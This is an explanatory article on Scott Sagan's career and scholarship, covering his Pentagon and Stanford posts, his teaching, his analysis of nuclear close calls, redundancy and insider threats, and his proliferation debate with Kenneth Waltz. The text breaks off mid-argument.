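# Scott Sagan: Career and Work on Nuclear Weapons, Accidents and Ethics

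## Who is Scott Sagan, and what posts has he held?

Scott D. Sagan (born 1955) is an American political scientist at Stanford University. He is best known for studying how organizations handle nuclear weapons, why states build them, and how ethics, law and public opinion bear on their use. Three terms recur throughout his work. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment a state uses to keep its nuclear weapons safe, put them on alert and order their use. Proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them.

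### Education and the Pentagon

Sagan earned a bachelor's degree in government, with high honors, from Oberlin College in Ohio in 1977. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Sagan (2026) lists two articles published in British military journals in 1976, the year before he graduated. One was on Senator Mike Mansfield and the NATO alliance, and the other, written with Phil Williams, was on demands in Congress that American troops leave Western Europe. In 1979 he published an article in *Foreign Policy* on the lessons of the alert of US forces during the 1973 Yom Kippur War.

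Sagan received a doctorate in political science from Harvard in 1983. His thesis, "Deterrence and Decision", criticized modern deterrence theory on historical grounds and won the American Political Science Association's Helen Dwight Reid Award for the year's best dissertation in international relations, law and politics. He also co-authored *Living with Nuclear Weapons*, published that year, with five much more senior Harvard figures, including Samuel Huntington and Joseph Nye. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral fellow in Harvard's Avoiding Nuclear War project.

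Sagan then spent 1984–85 at the Pentagon on a Council on Foreign Relations fellowship that places scholars in government. He worked in the Organization of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the staff that served the heads of the American armed services, as special assistant to its director and as a staff officer in its Nuclear/Chemical Division. In 1985–86 he held a research fellowship at Harvard while working as a consultant to the division's Strategic Nuclear Policy Branch.

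Van Dusen's *Scott Sagan*, the summary of an interview she recorded for the *Palo Alto Weekly* in 2012, describes the period as two years in a windowless basement room, working on the operational side of nuclear arms. The two years must be the fellowship and the consultancy together. Sagan told her that the experience was pivotal because it convinced him that officials need data, theories and evidence from research to make better nuclear policy. The experience seems to have helped his research too. Over the next few years he published on how nuclear alerts work in a crisis (1985), on the briefing that President Kennedy received on the American nuclear war plan (1987) and on military rules of engagement (1991), all subjects close to the daily work of a nuclear staff.

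### Stanford and CISAC

After a year as a lecturer in Harvard's government department, Sagan moved to Stanford in 1987 as an assistant professor of political science. He became an associate professor in 1995 and a full professor in 2001. He chaired the university's International Relations Program from 1995 to 1997 and was vice-chairman of his department from 1996 to 1999. He has been the Caroline S.G. Munro Professor of Political Science since at least 2010.

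Much of his influence at Stanford has come through a second institution, the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). It grew out of an undergraduate course on arms control that the China scholar John Lewis, the lawyer John Barton and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky began teaching in 1970. Barton recalled at the center's 25th anniversary that Lewis lectured on deterrence theory, Panofsky and his fellow physicist Sidney Drell on the weapons, Barton himself on nonproliferation, and Joshua Lederberg of the medical school on chemical and biological warfare (CISAC transcript, 2009). Stanford formally established the center on May 16, 1983, as the Center for International Security and Arms Control.

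Lewis and Drell were CISAC's first co-directors, and a social scientist has shared the post with a natural scientist or engineer ever since. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies (FSI), CISAC's parent body, says in *James Fearon to Co-Lead the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026) that this arrangement reflects a belief that hard security problems need scholars with different training. For instance, whether a reactor program could yield a bomb depends partly on physics and partly on what a government wants and can organize.

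Sagan first took the social science post in 1998 and left it in 2011, the year given in his CV, though FSI gives 2012. CISAC reported at the time that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor, took over from him on September 1, 2011, joining Siegfried Hecker, who held the science post. When CISAC announced the change in November 2010, Sagan called the center "a small national treasure inside this great university" and said he would remain there as a faculty member.

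He returned as co-director in 2021 alongside Rodney Ewing, a geologist who studied how materials used in radioactive waste disposal behave over very long periods. They led the center together until Ewing died in 2024. New programs from these years include a policy laboratory on Indo-Pacific security, led by Oriana Skylar Mastro, and a fellowship for scientists, engineers, historians and social scientists working on Indian and American security. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist known for his work on bargaining and the causes of war, succeeded Sagan on September 16, 2026. Older biographies and Sagan's January 2026 CV list him as co-director. CISAC's current profile, *Scott D. Sagan*, lists him as a former co-director and a senior fellow.

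Raising money was a large part of the job. Sagan lists six grants from the Carnegie Corporation of New York between 1998 and 2012, worth about $7.5 million, for general programs with titles such as "International Security in a Changing World". He also lists three from the MacArthur Foundation between 2011 and 2022, worth nearly $6 million, two of which were meant to develop a new generation of specialists in nuclear security, safety and energy.

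### Projects at the American Academy

Since 2007 Sagan has also done much of his organizing through the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society that runs policy studies. The Academy elected him a fellow in 2008. He also served on a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 1995–96. His CV abbreviates the Academy's name to AAAS, which is also the Association's abbreviation.

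By then he was co-chairing its Global Nuclear Future Initiative with Steven Miller of Harvard, a post he held until 2014, when he became a senior adviser. The project started from the concern that, although nuclear power could help meet growing demand for energy without carbon emissions, more reactors in more countries would also mean more places from which weapons material or know-how might leak. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Three Foundations Award $1.6 Million*, described the aim as finding and promoting ways to reduce those security risks by bringing together engineers, industry and policy people, and academics. The initiative's later, more specific goals were to make it less likely that terrorists could steal material from a nuclear facility and to promote fuel-cycle arrangements shared by several countries, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Carnegie Corporation,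 Other Major Foundations Provide $1 Million* (2015).

The initiative's main publication was a pair of special issues of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, in fall 2009 and winter 2010, which Sagan and Miller edited. The Academy also reprinted Sagan's essay on disarmament as a separate paper with comments from seven other specialists, and in 2014 it published the guide to insider threats that he wrote with Matthew Bunn of Harvard. The Academy's *Outreach Activities of the Global Nuclear Future Initiative* lists conferences in Hanoi in 2012 and Bali in 2014 on the arrival of nuclear power in Southeast Asia. The Academy credits the initiative with influencing the outcome of the 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. That is the sponsor's own judgment, and it is difficult to trace one study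 group's influence on a negotiation among so many governments.

From 2014 to 2019 Sagan chaired a second project, New Dilemmas in Ethics, Technology, and War. It responded to the complaint that philosophers, lawyers, soldiers and political scientists were each discussing the ethics of new military technology among themselves, four decades after Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* had set the terms of the modern debate. FSI's *New project looks at ethics of technology and war* describes a series of small workshops that brought those groups together with physicians, historians and statesmen. The project produced two more issues of *Daedalus*, in fall 2016 and winter 2017, both with articles by Sagan. The contributors also held briefings in Geneva, where they met the World Health Organization, the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences'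 *Project Outreach Activities*. In April 2017 the project ran a workshop at Stanford with the US Air Force Academy.

In a third, standing role, Sagan co-chairs the Academy's Committee on International Security Studies, which shapes its work on global security. Sagan dates his service as co-chair from January 2018, though the Academy's *Fall 2023 Bulletin* (2023) lists him as sole chair. The *Fall 2025 Bulletin* (2025) lists him as co-chair with Jennifer Welsh of McGill University.

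In December 2025 Sagan, Welsh and Rose McDermott of Brown University chaired a two-day American Academy meeting on the state of their field. *The Future of Security Studies* (Peach and Poulin 2026) reports that the participants worried most about the supply of experts. Foundations and the US government had cut funding. The Defense Department's Minerva program for social science ended in 2025, the Stanton Foundation closed, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had paid for much of Sagan's training work at CISAC, stopped funding nuclear security. When one consortium offered $5.4 million for projects on reducing nuclear dangers, it received five hundred applications and could fund twelve.

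Shifting interest added to the funding problem. Students and funders follow the crisis of the day, so expertise on nuclear weapons declined in the early 2000s, when terrorism dominated the news, and was scarce when nuclear weapons became central to international politics again. On newer subjects, specialists in computer science and epidemiology at the meeting argued that AI-powered military technology and biological weapons are easier to obtain than conventional arms and harder to trace, which makes deterrence harder to apply. Sagan has co-written a report on the same theme, which CISAC summarizes as a call to sustain research, education and opportunities for the next generation of security scholars.

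### Teaching

Sagan has taught courses ranging from large undergraduate lectures on international security to doctoral seminars on international relations theory. One course, "Managing Hazardous Technologies", was closely related to his research on accidents. Much of the teaching is distinctive because students play roles, a practice that began at Stanford before Sagan arrived. Barton remembered student simulations of Soviet-American arms talks in the 1970s. The original arms control course continues as "International Security in a Changing World", which Sagan has taught. Stanford Magazine describes how more than a hundred students at a time have spent two days in the course negotiating a fictional crisis.

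Sagan has taught the ethics and law of war to undergraduates and law students together, with Allen Weiner, a Stanford law professor and former State Department lawyer. FSI's *Students simulate White House war-room drama in class* describes one final session, in which Sagan played President Obama and Weiner played Vice President Biden. About 20 students played cabinet members and advisers. They had three hours to decide how to respond to intelligence that the Syrian government was about to use chemical weapons, with 6,000 American troops soon to be within reach. They could withdraw the troops, bomb with conventional weapons and perhaps kill thousands of civilians by accident, or destroy the underground chemical weapons stores with nuclear weapons.

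An army colonel who had commanded troops in Afghanistan briefed them on likely casualties under each option. The student lawyers argued that a preventive strike would be illegal, but that a strike against an imminent and unavoidable attack might be allowed. Another law student warned that using a nuclear weapon against a country that had none would open a Pandora's box, whatever the Syrians did first. By the end, most of the room leaned toward an immediate conventional strike on the stores. Weiner argued that students who must apply just war theory and international law to a real problem understand both better than students who learn them as doctrine. The two have also offered a version for first-year students, which ends in a similar simulation, according to CISAC's *Rules of War*.

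Sagan taught "The Face of Battle," a three-week seminar for rising sophomores, with Joseph Felter, a retired Special Forces colonel. It centered on the staff ride, a Prussian technique that the US military adopted in 1906, in which officers walk a battlefield and work through the decisions made there. Stanford Magazine's *Dropped Into History* (2017) follows one class to Gettysburg and then to the Little Bighorn in Montana, where Lakota and Cheyenne warriors destroyed George Custer's command in 1876. Each student researched four historical people, two for each battle, and gave a speech in character as each one at the spot where that person had made a choice, fought or died. Tom Freeland, a theater scholar, coached them. The roles included famous commanders and noncombatants such as Mo-nah-se-tah, a Cheyenne woman whom Custer had taken captive years before.

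Sagan ran the exercise because he thought people mostly learn about war from the viewpoint of the leaders who choose it, and that what those leaders think is often far from what is happening to the people who shoot and suffer. In CISAC's *Custer makes last stand in Stanford T-shirts and Ray-Bans*, a report on an earlier class, he also recommended the Little Bighorn for its practical lessons about counterinsurgency, in which fighting often takes place in villages. That class also visited Pentagon officials and studied the recent campaign in Afghanistan's Korengal Valley. Civilian political scientists have only recently started using staff rides, and *Staff Rides as Pedagogical Practice* cites Sagan's course as one example.

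Sagan has won several awards for his teaching. Stanford gave him its Hoagland Prize for undergraduate teaching in 1996 and its Dean's Award for Distinguished Teaching in 1998–99. The International Studies Association, the main professional body in his field, honored him for innovative teaching in 2008. The Monterey Institute recognized his contribution to nonproliferation education in 2009, and the Northern California branch of the honor society Phi Beta Kappa honored him for teaching excellence in 2020.

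Sagan has chaired or co-chaired 14 doctoral committees, from John Arquilla's in 1991 to Leah Matchett's in 2023. Only two of the dissertations have the word "nuclear" in their titles. The rest cover subjects such as China's settlement of its territorial disputes (Taylor Fravel), how states die (Tanisha Fazal, who won the same dissertation prize as Sagan) and how terrorist groups trade off security against efficiency and control (Jacob Shapiro). Fazal and Fravel now sit on the American Academy committee that Sagan co-chairs. Alexander Montgomery, who wrote on American efforts to stop nuclear programs abroad, co-wrote an article with Sagan about predicting proliferation and later debated him in print about the protection of civilians.

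### Advisory posts and honors

Sagan continued to advise the government after leaving the Joint Chiefs. He consulted for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the RAND Corporation from 1987 to 1991, and for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, from 1989 to 1995. In 2008–09 he advised the commission Congress set up to review the country's strategic posture. He has also served on two committees of the National Academies, which advise the government on science. One examined the proliferation risks of nuclear fuel cycles (2011–13), and the other examined methods for analyzing the risk of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism (2021–24).

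Since February 2020 he has been a member of the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which sets the magazine's Doomsday Clock each year. He sat on the board of the Federation of American Scientists from 2010 to 2015, and since 2022 he has been on the board of Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work on arms control. He also told Political Science Now, in *Meet 2018 Carnegie Fellow Scott D. Sagan*, that younger scholars should travel to present their work after publishing it, speaking to universities, think tanks, officials and military officers.

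Sagan received most of his research honors after 2010. The security section of the International Studies Association named him its Distinguished Scholar in 2013. In 2015 the National Academy of Sciences gave him the William and Katherine Estes Award, a prize for behavioral research that improves understanding of the risk of nuclear war. In 2017 he received the International Studies Association's Susan Strange Award, given to the scholar who has done most to challenge conventional wisdom and complacency in the field. In 2018 he received a $200,000 Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, which freed him from teaching for a year to run survey experiments on war and ethics in four countries. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave him its Thérèse Delpech Memorial Award in 2022 for service to the community of nuclear policy experts outside government. For 2026–27 he holds a new fellowship in nuclear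 ethics and security at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs.

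## Why did he conclude that nuclear accidents cannot be ruled out?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified files to identify a series of close calls with U.S. nuclear weapons that outsiders had known little about. Many scholars and officials had considered the arsenal safe because the United States had kept nuclear weapons for more than forty years without an accidental nuclear explosion by the end of the Cold War. Sagan, who had worked on nuclear operations at the Pentagon, concluded that there is a limit to how safe any organization can make weapons that it must also keep ready to fire. He did not accuse the military of incompetence.

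### Two theories of accidents

Sagan began with two schools of thought about dangerous technology. High reliability theory is the view that well-designed and well-managed organizations can run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. Its proponents often cited American aircraft carriers as an example. The theory came largely from a group at Berkeley around the political scientist Todd LaPorte. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) follows their work over two decades.

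These theorists did not think that people are perfectly rational, but they believed, in Sagan's words, that good organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019). In their view, such organizations do this through leaders who put safety first, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training, and learning from mistakes. These organizations also rely on redundancy, backing up a part, person or procedure with others so that one failure does not bring down the whole system.

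Normal accident theory is more pessimistic. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which he blamed on the system rather than the operators. He held that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. For example, a leaking pipe might short out the control panel of an unrelated pump, leaving the operators with two alarms that seem unconnected. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. In a chemical plant, overheating in one vessel can set off the next within seconds. A university is more loosely coupled, because it can reschedule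 a class if the lecturer is away for a week.

Sagan added more politics to this theory. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, written with Kenneth Waltz, he describes organizations as "groups of self-interested and competitive subunits and actors", and cites Perrow's view that conflict within them is inevitable. A weapon's crew may want something different from their commander, and a field unit may want something different from headquarters. A unit that earns its reputation by being ready for war has a reason to accept a higher risk of accidents. Officers may also be blamed for mishaps they report, so they leave things out, and the organization then tries to learn from an inaccurate history.

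Sagan turned the two schools into rival predictions about the American nuclear arsenal:

| Subject | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first and the organization follows | Safety competes with readiness and with the interests of each unit |
| Redundancy | Backups make the whole safer than its parts | Backups add hidden connections and encourage risk-taking |
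| Training | Drills and discipline prepare people for emergencies | Nobody can rehearse a failure that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organizations correct their procedures after mistakes | Fear of blame distorts reports, so similar failures return |

He chose a case that seemed to favor the optimists. Nuclear commands had plenty of money and strict discipline, and everyone in them had good reason to fear an accident. If the pessimists' predictions held even there, they probably held for less careful organizations too.

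### Close calls in the Cuban missile crisis

The archives had the most material on October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and put its forces on DEFCON 3, a high level of alert. Phillips, a physician who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, retells many of the incidents in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, following Sagan where sources disagree.

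Around midnight on October 25, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the klaxon ordering nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during DEFCON 3, so they believed war had begun. A call to Duluth revealed the mistake, and someone raced a car from the command center to signal the planes to stop as they started down the runway. The alarm system was meant to protect the bases, but it spread one guard's mistake to another state, and the ban on practice alerts removed the pilots' best reason to doubt the alarm.

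Three days later, just before 9 a.m., radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile was about to land near Tampa, Florida. Their station was running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, which cites Sagan's account, the overlapping radars that should have checked the report were not operating. The office that normally told Moorestown about passing satellites was instead doing other work because of the crisis. NORAD, the command responsible for warning of an attack, alerted its whole force, then learned that nothing had exploded at the predicted time.

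That afternoon a radar at Laredo, Texas, which had just come into operation, mistook another satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD thought the report came from Moorestown, so it gave the report more credence. Again, no impact followed. The military had hurried new radars into service to improve warning, and one of them produced this false alarm.

In another incident, nobody intervened to stop a missile test. While crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California were fitting nuclear warheads to the other missiles there, they left one Atlas missile in its test configuration. They launched it over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on October 26, as scheduled, without further orders from Washington. The president's advisers, who were watching the missiles in Cuba, did not know that the test was still on. Michael Krepon, who quotes Sagan's account in *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons*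 (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), adds that Moscow fortunately had no early-warning satellite in orbit at the time.

### The bomber at Thule

The 1968 crash at Thule, Greenland, is perhaps the clearest example of a safeguard that created a new danger, and an earlier failure helps explain it. Thule had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. On November 24, 1961, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, lost contact with Thule and NORAD at the same moment. The lines supposedly took separate routes, so an attack seemed a plausible explanation, and bomber crews across the country started their engines. The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule then reached the station by radio and learned that it was unharmed. Phillips traces the failure to an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado through which all the lines ran. The telephone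 company had assured the government that there were redundant circuits but had not provided them.

By 1968 the Strategic Air Command (SAC) had three ways to check on its base at Thule, Greenland: direct radio, a "bomb alarm" that detected the flash of a nuclear explosion, and a radio link through a B-52 on patrol nearby. On January 21 a fire broke out on the patrolling plane. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at the base, but the fire got worse and the crew had to bail out before they could contact SAC. The abandoned bomber flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore with four nuclear bombs aboard. Their conventional explosives went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

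Phillips reports that the weapons of the time could not be guaranteed against an accidental nuclear explosion. If a bomb had caused one near the Thule base, the radio and the bomber would both have gone silent and the bomb alarm would have shown red. SAC expected to see the same signs after a Soviet attack on the base. The warning system had no way to distinguish an accident from an attack, and the map of patrol routes that the president had approved showed no flights near the base. The United States stopped flying bombers on airborne alert the day after the crash.

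### Learning from false warnings

The military did learn from some of these events. On October 26, 1962, a Titan II test launch from Florida briefly worried the Moorestown operators, and commanders then ordered that warning radars receive advance notice of such tests. The order did not prevent the confusion over the test tape two days after the launch. Purcell, in a review of *The Limits of Safety*, notes that Sagan used the alert of October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, to see how well earlier lessons had lasted. During that alert, a different fault led to much the same result as at Volk Field. Mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base, and B-52 crews started their engines before the duty officer recalled them.

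On November 9, 1979, seventeen years after Moorestown, a tape again caused a false warning when an exercise running on a NORAD computer appeared at four command centers as a full-scale Soviet attack. Bomber crews prepared for takeoff, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officials stood down after six minutes because radars and satellites showed no missiles. The government then fixed the tape problem by building a separate site for testing. But on June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip made the screens show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and it happened again three days later while engineers were still looking for the cause.

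Officials disagreed about what these alarms meant. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by the complacency about them. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a collection of declassified records, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them under control. Each repair fixed the last fault, but the next had a different cause, which fits normal accident theory well. But Sagan also thought that political maneuvering and even cover-ups had kept the military from learning as much as it could have.

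Sagan ultimately judged the commanders fairly generously. In a passage transcribed by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he says that political leaders had asked for the impossible. They wanted forces that could always destroy their targets at a moment's notice and would never have a serious accident. He wrote that the military had less success than the public knew, but "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

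### When backups reduce safety

Sagan returned to the subject of redundancy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts told Congress that nuclear facilities needed more guards. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding guards could backfire.

He accepted the engineering argument for backups, which assumes that they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that two independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, so that both fail together one time in a hundred. If a shared cause, such as a power cut, also disables both one time in twenty, the chance of losing both rises to about six in a hundred (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would lower the chance of losing them all only to about five in a hundred, because the power cut would disable that one too.

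Sagan identified three problems with adding backups, including extra guards. The first is that a single cause can make several of them fail together. For guards, that cause could be a colleague working for the attackers, and each new recruit makes it more likely that the force contains one. The second is shirking, where people take less care when they think that others will do the job. The third is overcompensation, where people run a system harder or take more chances once they know it has backups. The design researcher Don Norman gives everyday examples in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than a hundred people had taken part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, yet it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspected that having so many reviewers was part of the reason nobody caught the error.

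In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same journal, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards are not like spare machine parts but questioned Sagan's numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and every extra guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise succeed or fail independently, two of them stop 84 percent of attacks, four stop 76 percent, and six stop none. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard multiplied the others' effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The force then did much better than in Sagan's example and never collapsed.

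Bunn thought his version more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces, but he had no data to settle the matter either. He pointed out that a larger force could also make each guard perform better. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if they thought they could win. He proposed collecting evidence from the mock attacks that regulators already staged. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but finding out how strong it is at a real power plant takes data from real plants. Sagan's paper is best read as a reason to check whether more guards would help before hiring them, and Bunn noted that it did not recommend against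 more guards.

### Threats from inside

Ten years later the two men wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) for people who run nuclear security. It starts from the fact that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Because nuclear operators share few details of security failures, Bunn and Sagan also took cases from banks, armies, intelligence agencies and bodyguards.

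Their first lesson is that managers should not assume that insiders are a problem only for other organizations. In 1984, after Indira Gandhi ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused for political reasons, and two of them killed her. Background checks are not enough, because criminals can coerce an honest employee. For redundancy, a bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open the vault together. In 2004 thieves got past this rule by taking both men's families hostage, which put both managers under the same threat.

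Other lessons are about warnings that people see and ignore. Major Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, yet all his formal evaluations were positive. Two counterterrorism offices each thought the other was monitoring his emails to a radical cleric. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which stores enough uranium for thousands of weapons. They set off several detectors, but the new detection system produced ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking.

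Bunn and Sagan advise managers to plan for several insiders working together and never to depend on one barrier. They also recommend hiring people who think like hackers to look for weaknesses. Some of their advice costs little to follow, such as dealing with bullying bosses and acting on complaints, since disgruntled staff are more likely to become a threat. At one Russian institute, Bunn found that staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation monitors every Thursday because emissions from a neighboring building set it off that day. An employee could have used this routine to time a theft.

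### Do near misses show that the system was failing?

Perrow was pleased with what Sagan had done with his theory. In a review that Sagan's publisher quotes, he wrote that the book brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". LaPorte complained in a 1994 reply, "A Strawman Speaks Up", that Sagan had given the Berkeley group a more optimistic theory than it held.

LaPorte had a point. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, quotes a summary in which the reliability school holds that "extremely safe operations are possible" and Perrow's school holds that serious accidents are inevitable. Both claims can be true. An arsenal with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year is extremely safe by most standards, but it would almost certainly have a disaster if it lasted ten thousand years. The important disagreement is about the rate of serious accidents,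 which Sagan's case studies cannot measure.

The safety engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues think that the two schools have talked past each other, partly because they did not distinguish reliability from safety. A reliable component can still be dangerous. The Volk Field klaxon correctly sounded when it received a signal, and armed planes nearly took off as a result. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) also argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the optimistic reliability school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

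The political scientist Bradley Thayer attacked the conclusion more directly in a long 1994 review essay in *Security Studies*. He thought that Sagan and two other writers on nuclear command, Bruce Blair and Peter Feaver, had overstated the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war. Sagan replied in the same journal. The dispute is hard to settle because the same event can support either side. In a false alarm, something failed, but someone also caught the error, and many more steps lay between a radar operator's mistake and a president's order to fire.

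Redundancy worked as intended in 1979, when separate radars and satellites contradicted the NORAD computer within minutes, and the optimists can fairly claim that case. At Volk Field, catching the error took a phone call and a fast driver. At Moorestown, the backup radars were off, and officials learned of the error only by waiting to see whether Florida had been hit. At Thule, the outcome depended on how the bombs behaved in the crash. The system relied on improvisation and luck more often than its designers intended, though I would not say it was on the edge of collapse.

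The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. UNIDIR compares it to the experience of a turkey before Thanksgiving, when each day of being fed is further evidence that all is well. If the chance of an accidental explosion had been 1 percent a year, the United States would still have had about a 62 percent chance of getting from 1945 to 1993 without one. At 5 percent a year, that figure would have been about 9 percent. The clean record therefore makes a high risk unlikely but does little to rule out a small one. The Union of Concerned Scientists similarly concludes that only one or two safeguards failed in most incidents, so the chance of disaster was small but not zero.

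Sagan thinks a small risk of an accident is reason enough to change how countries keep their weapons. In *On the Brink*, his review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, he wrote that no sensible goal for the arsenal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. Taking missiles off high alert makes the system less tightly coupled, because it gives people more time to discover that a warning is false.

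### Artificial intelligence

Sagan has said little in public about AI. He mentioned it briefly to the press in July 2025 at the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War in Chicago. UChicago News reported that the three-day conference ended with 13 Nobel laureates and 40 nuclear experts appealing for a return to diplomacy. Sagan's remark was general, and he did not set out a theory of how AI would change the risk of nuclear accidents.

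## What did he argue about the spread of nuclear weapons and plans for their use?

In 1987 Sagan published the September 13, 1961 briefing to President Kennedy on the American nuclear war plan, with his own commentary. The government had released a censored version the year before. The plan, SIOP-62 (for Single Integrated Operational Plan), coordinated the opening nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Until then each American commander had made his own plan, and several commanders often aimed at the same target.

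### The war plan of 1961

*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1961 briefing, explains how planners narrowed more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations that they considered essential to attack. They covered these with 1,060 aim points, since one weapon could often destroy several installations. With 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet attack, the United States could launch essentially its alert force, 1,004 bombers and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours or more to prepare, it could launch 2,244 bombers and missiles carrying 3,267 weapons.

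The plan's 14 options differed in how much time the forces had to prepare, and therefore in how many could launch. They did not give the president 14 different sets of targets. He could order the attack in retaliation or preemptively, and he could spare Eastern European countries except for their defenses. He could also order commanders not to attack cities directly, but the briefing warned that carrying out only part of the plan involved "grave risks". Later waves of bombers depended on earlier ones to destroy air defenses, and weapons held back might not survive. The planners also doubted that the Soviets would notice any restraint. Many of the about 800 military aim points were close to cities, and fallout would help kill many millions of people even if cities were not attacked directly.

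These arguments were serious given the weapons of 1961, but they also served the interests of the organizations making them. In *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, Burr quotes Admiral Roy Johnson, who had been deputy director of the planning staff. Johnson recalled that Strategic Air Command (SAC) never seemed satisfied with killing a target once, because overkill increased its prestige and justified a larger budget.

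In *Moving Targets* (1989), his first book as sole author, Sagan favored second-strike counterforce, which means being able to absorb an attack and then hit the enemy's military forces rather than its cities. He opposed seeking a US ability to disarm the Soviet Union in a surprise attack, since that would give Moscow a reason to fire first in a crisis. But a missile accurate enough to destroy a silo in retaliation can also destroy one in a first strike, so an opponent has to judge how the other side intends to use it.

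### The debate with Waltz

Sagan's best-known opponent was Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of neorealism, which explains states' behavior mainly by their need to protect themselves in a world without a government above them. Their book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, appeared in 1995. The 2002 edition added discussion of India and Pakistan, terrorism and missile defense, and the 2012 edition added Iraq, Iran, North Korea and the abolition of nuclear weapons.

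Waltz argued that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation should deter an attack. Leaders sometimes start conventional wars because they expect to win with few losses, but anyone can see what might happen if a nuclear war got out of control. Leaders need only be "sensitive to costs", not wise, for this to work. Waltz thought that people who trusted Washington and Moscow with the bomb, but not poorer countries, were repeating an old imperial prejudice. He concluded that "the probability of major war among states having nuclear weapons approaches zero" and that the gradual spread of these weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared". Other scholars agreed about particular countries. John Mearsheimer, for example, thought the world would be safer if Germany, Ukraine and Japan had nuclear weapons.

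Sagan agreed that leaders would want to avoid nuclear war, but he objected that military organizations, with their own routines and interests, would operate the weapons. As in his work on accidents, he used the United States as a hard test of his argument, this time because its professional military was under firm civilian control. He expected worse problems where the army ran the government, or where civilians feared a coup so much that they promoted officers for loyalty rather than competence. He then examined three requirements for stable deterrence.

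A state that has nuclear weapons must not wage preventive war by attacking a rival to stop it from building a large arsenal. Waltz thought such an attack unlikely even before the rival had a bomb, because the attacker would have to keep striking or occupy the country. Once the rival had even a few weapons, he argued, it could retaliate. Sagan thought officers would be more tempted than civilians because they tend to see war as inevitable in the long run, which makes fighting now look better than fighting later. They also prefer to take the offensive, and they leave the postwar world to politicians.

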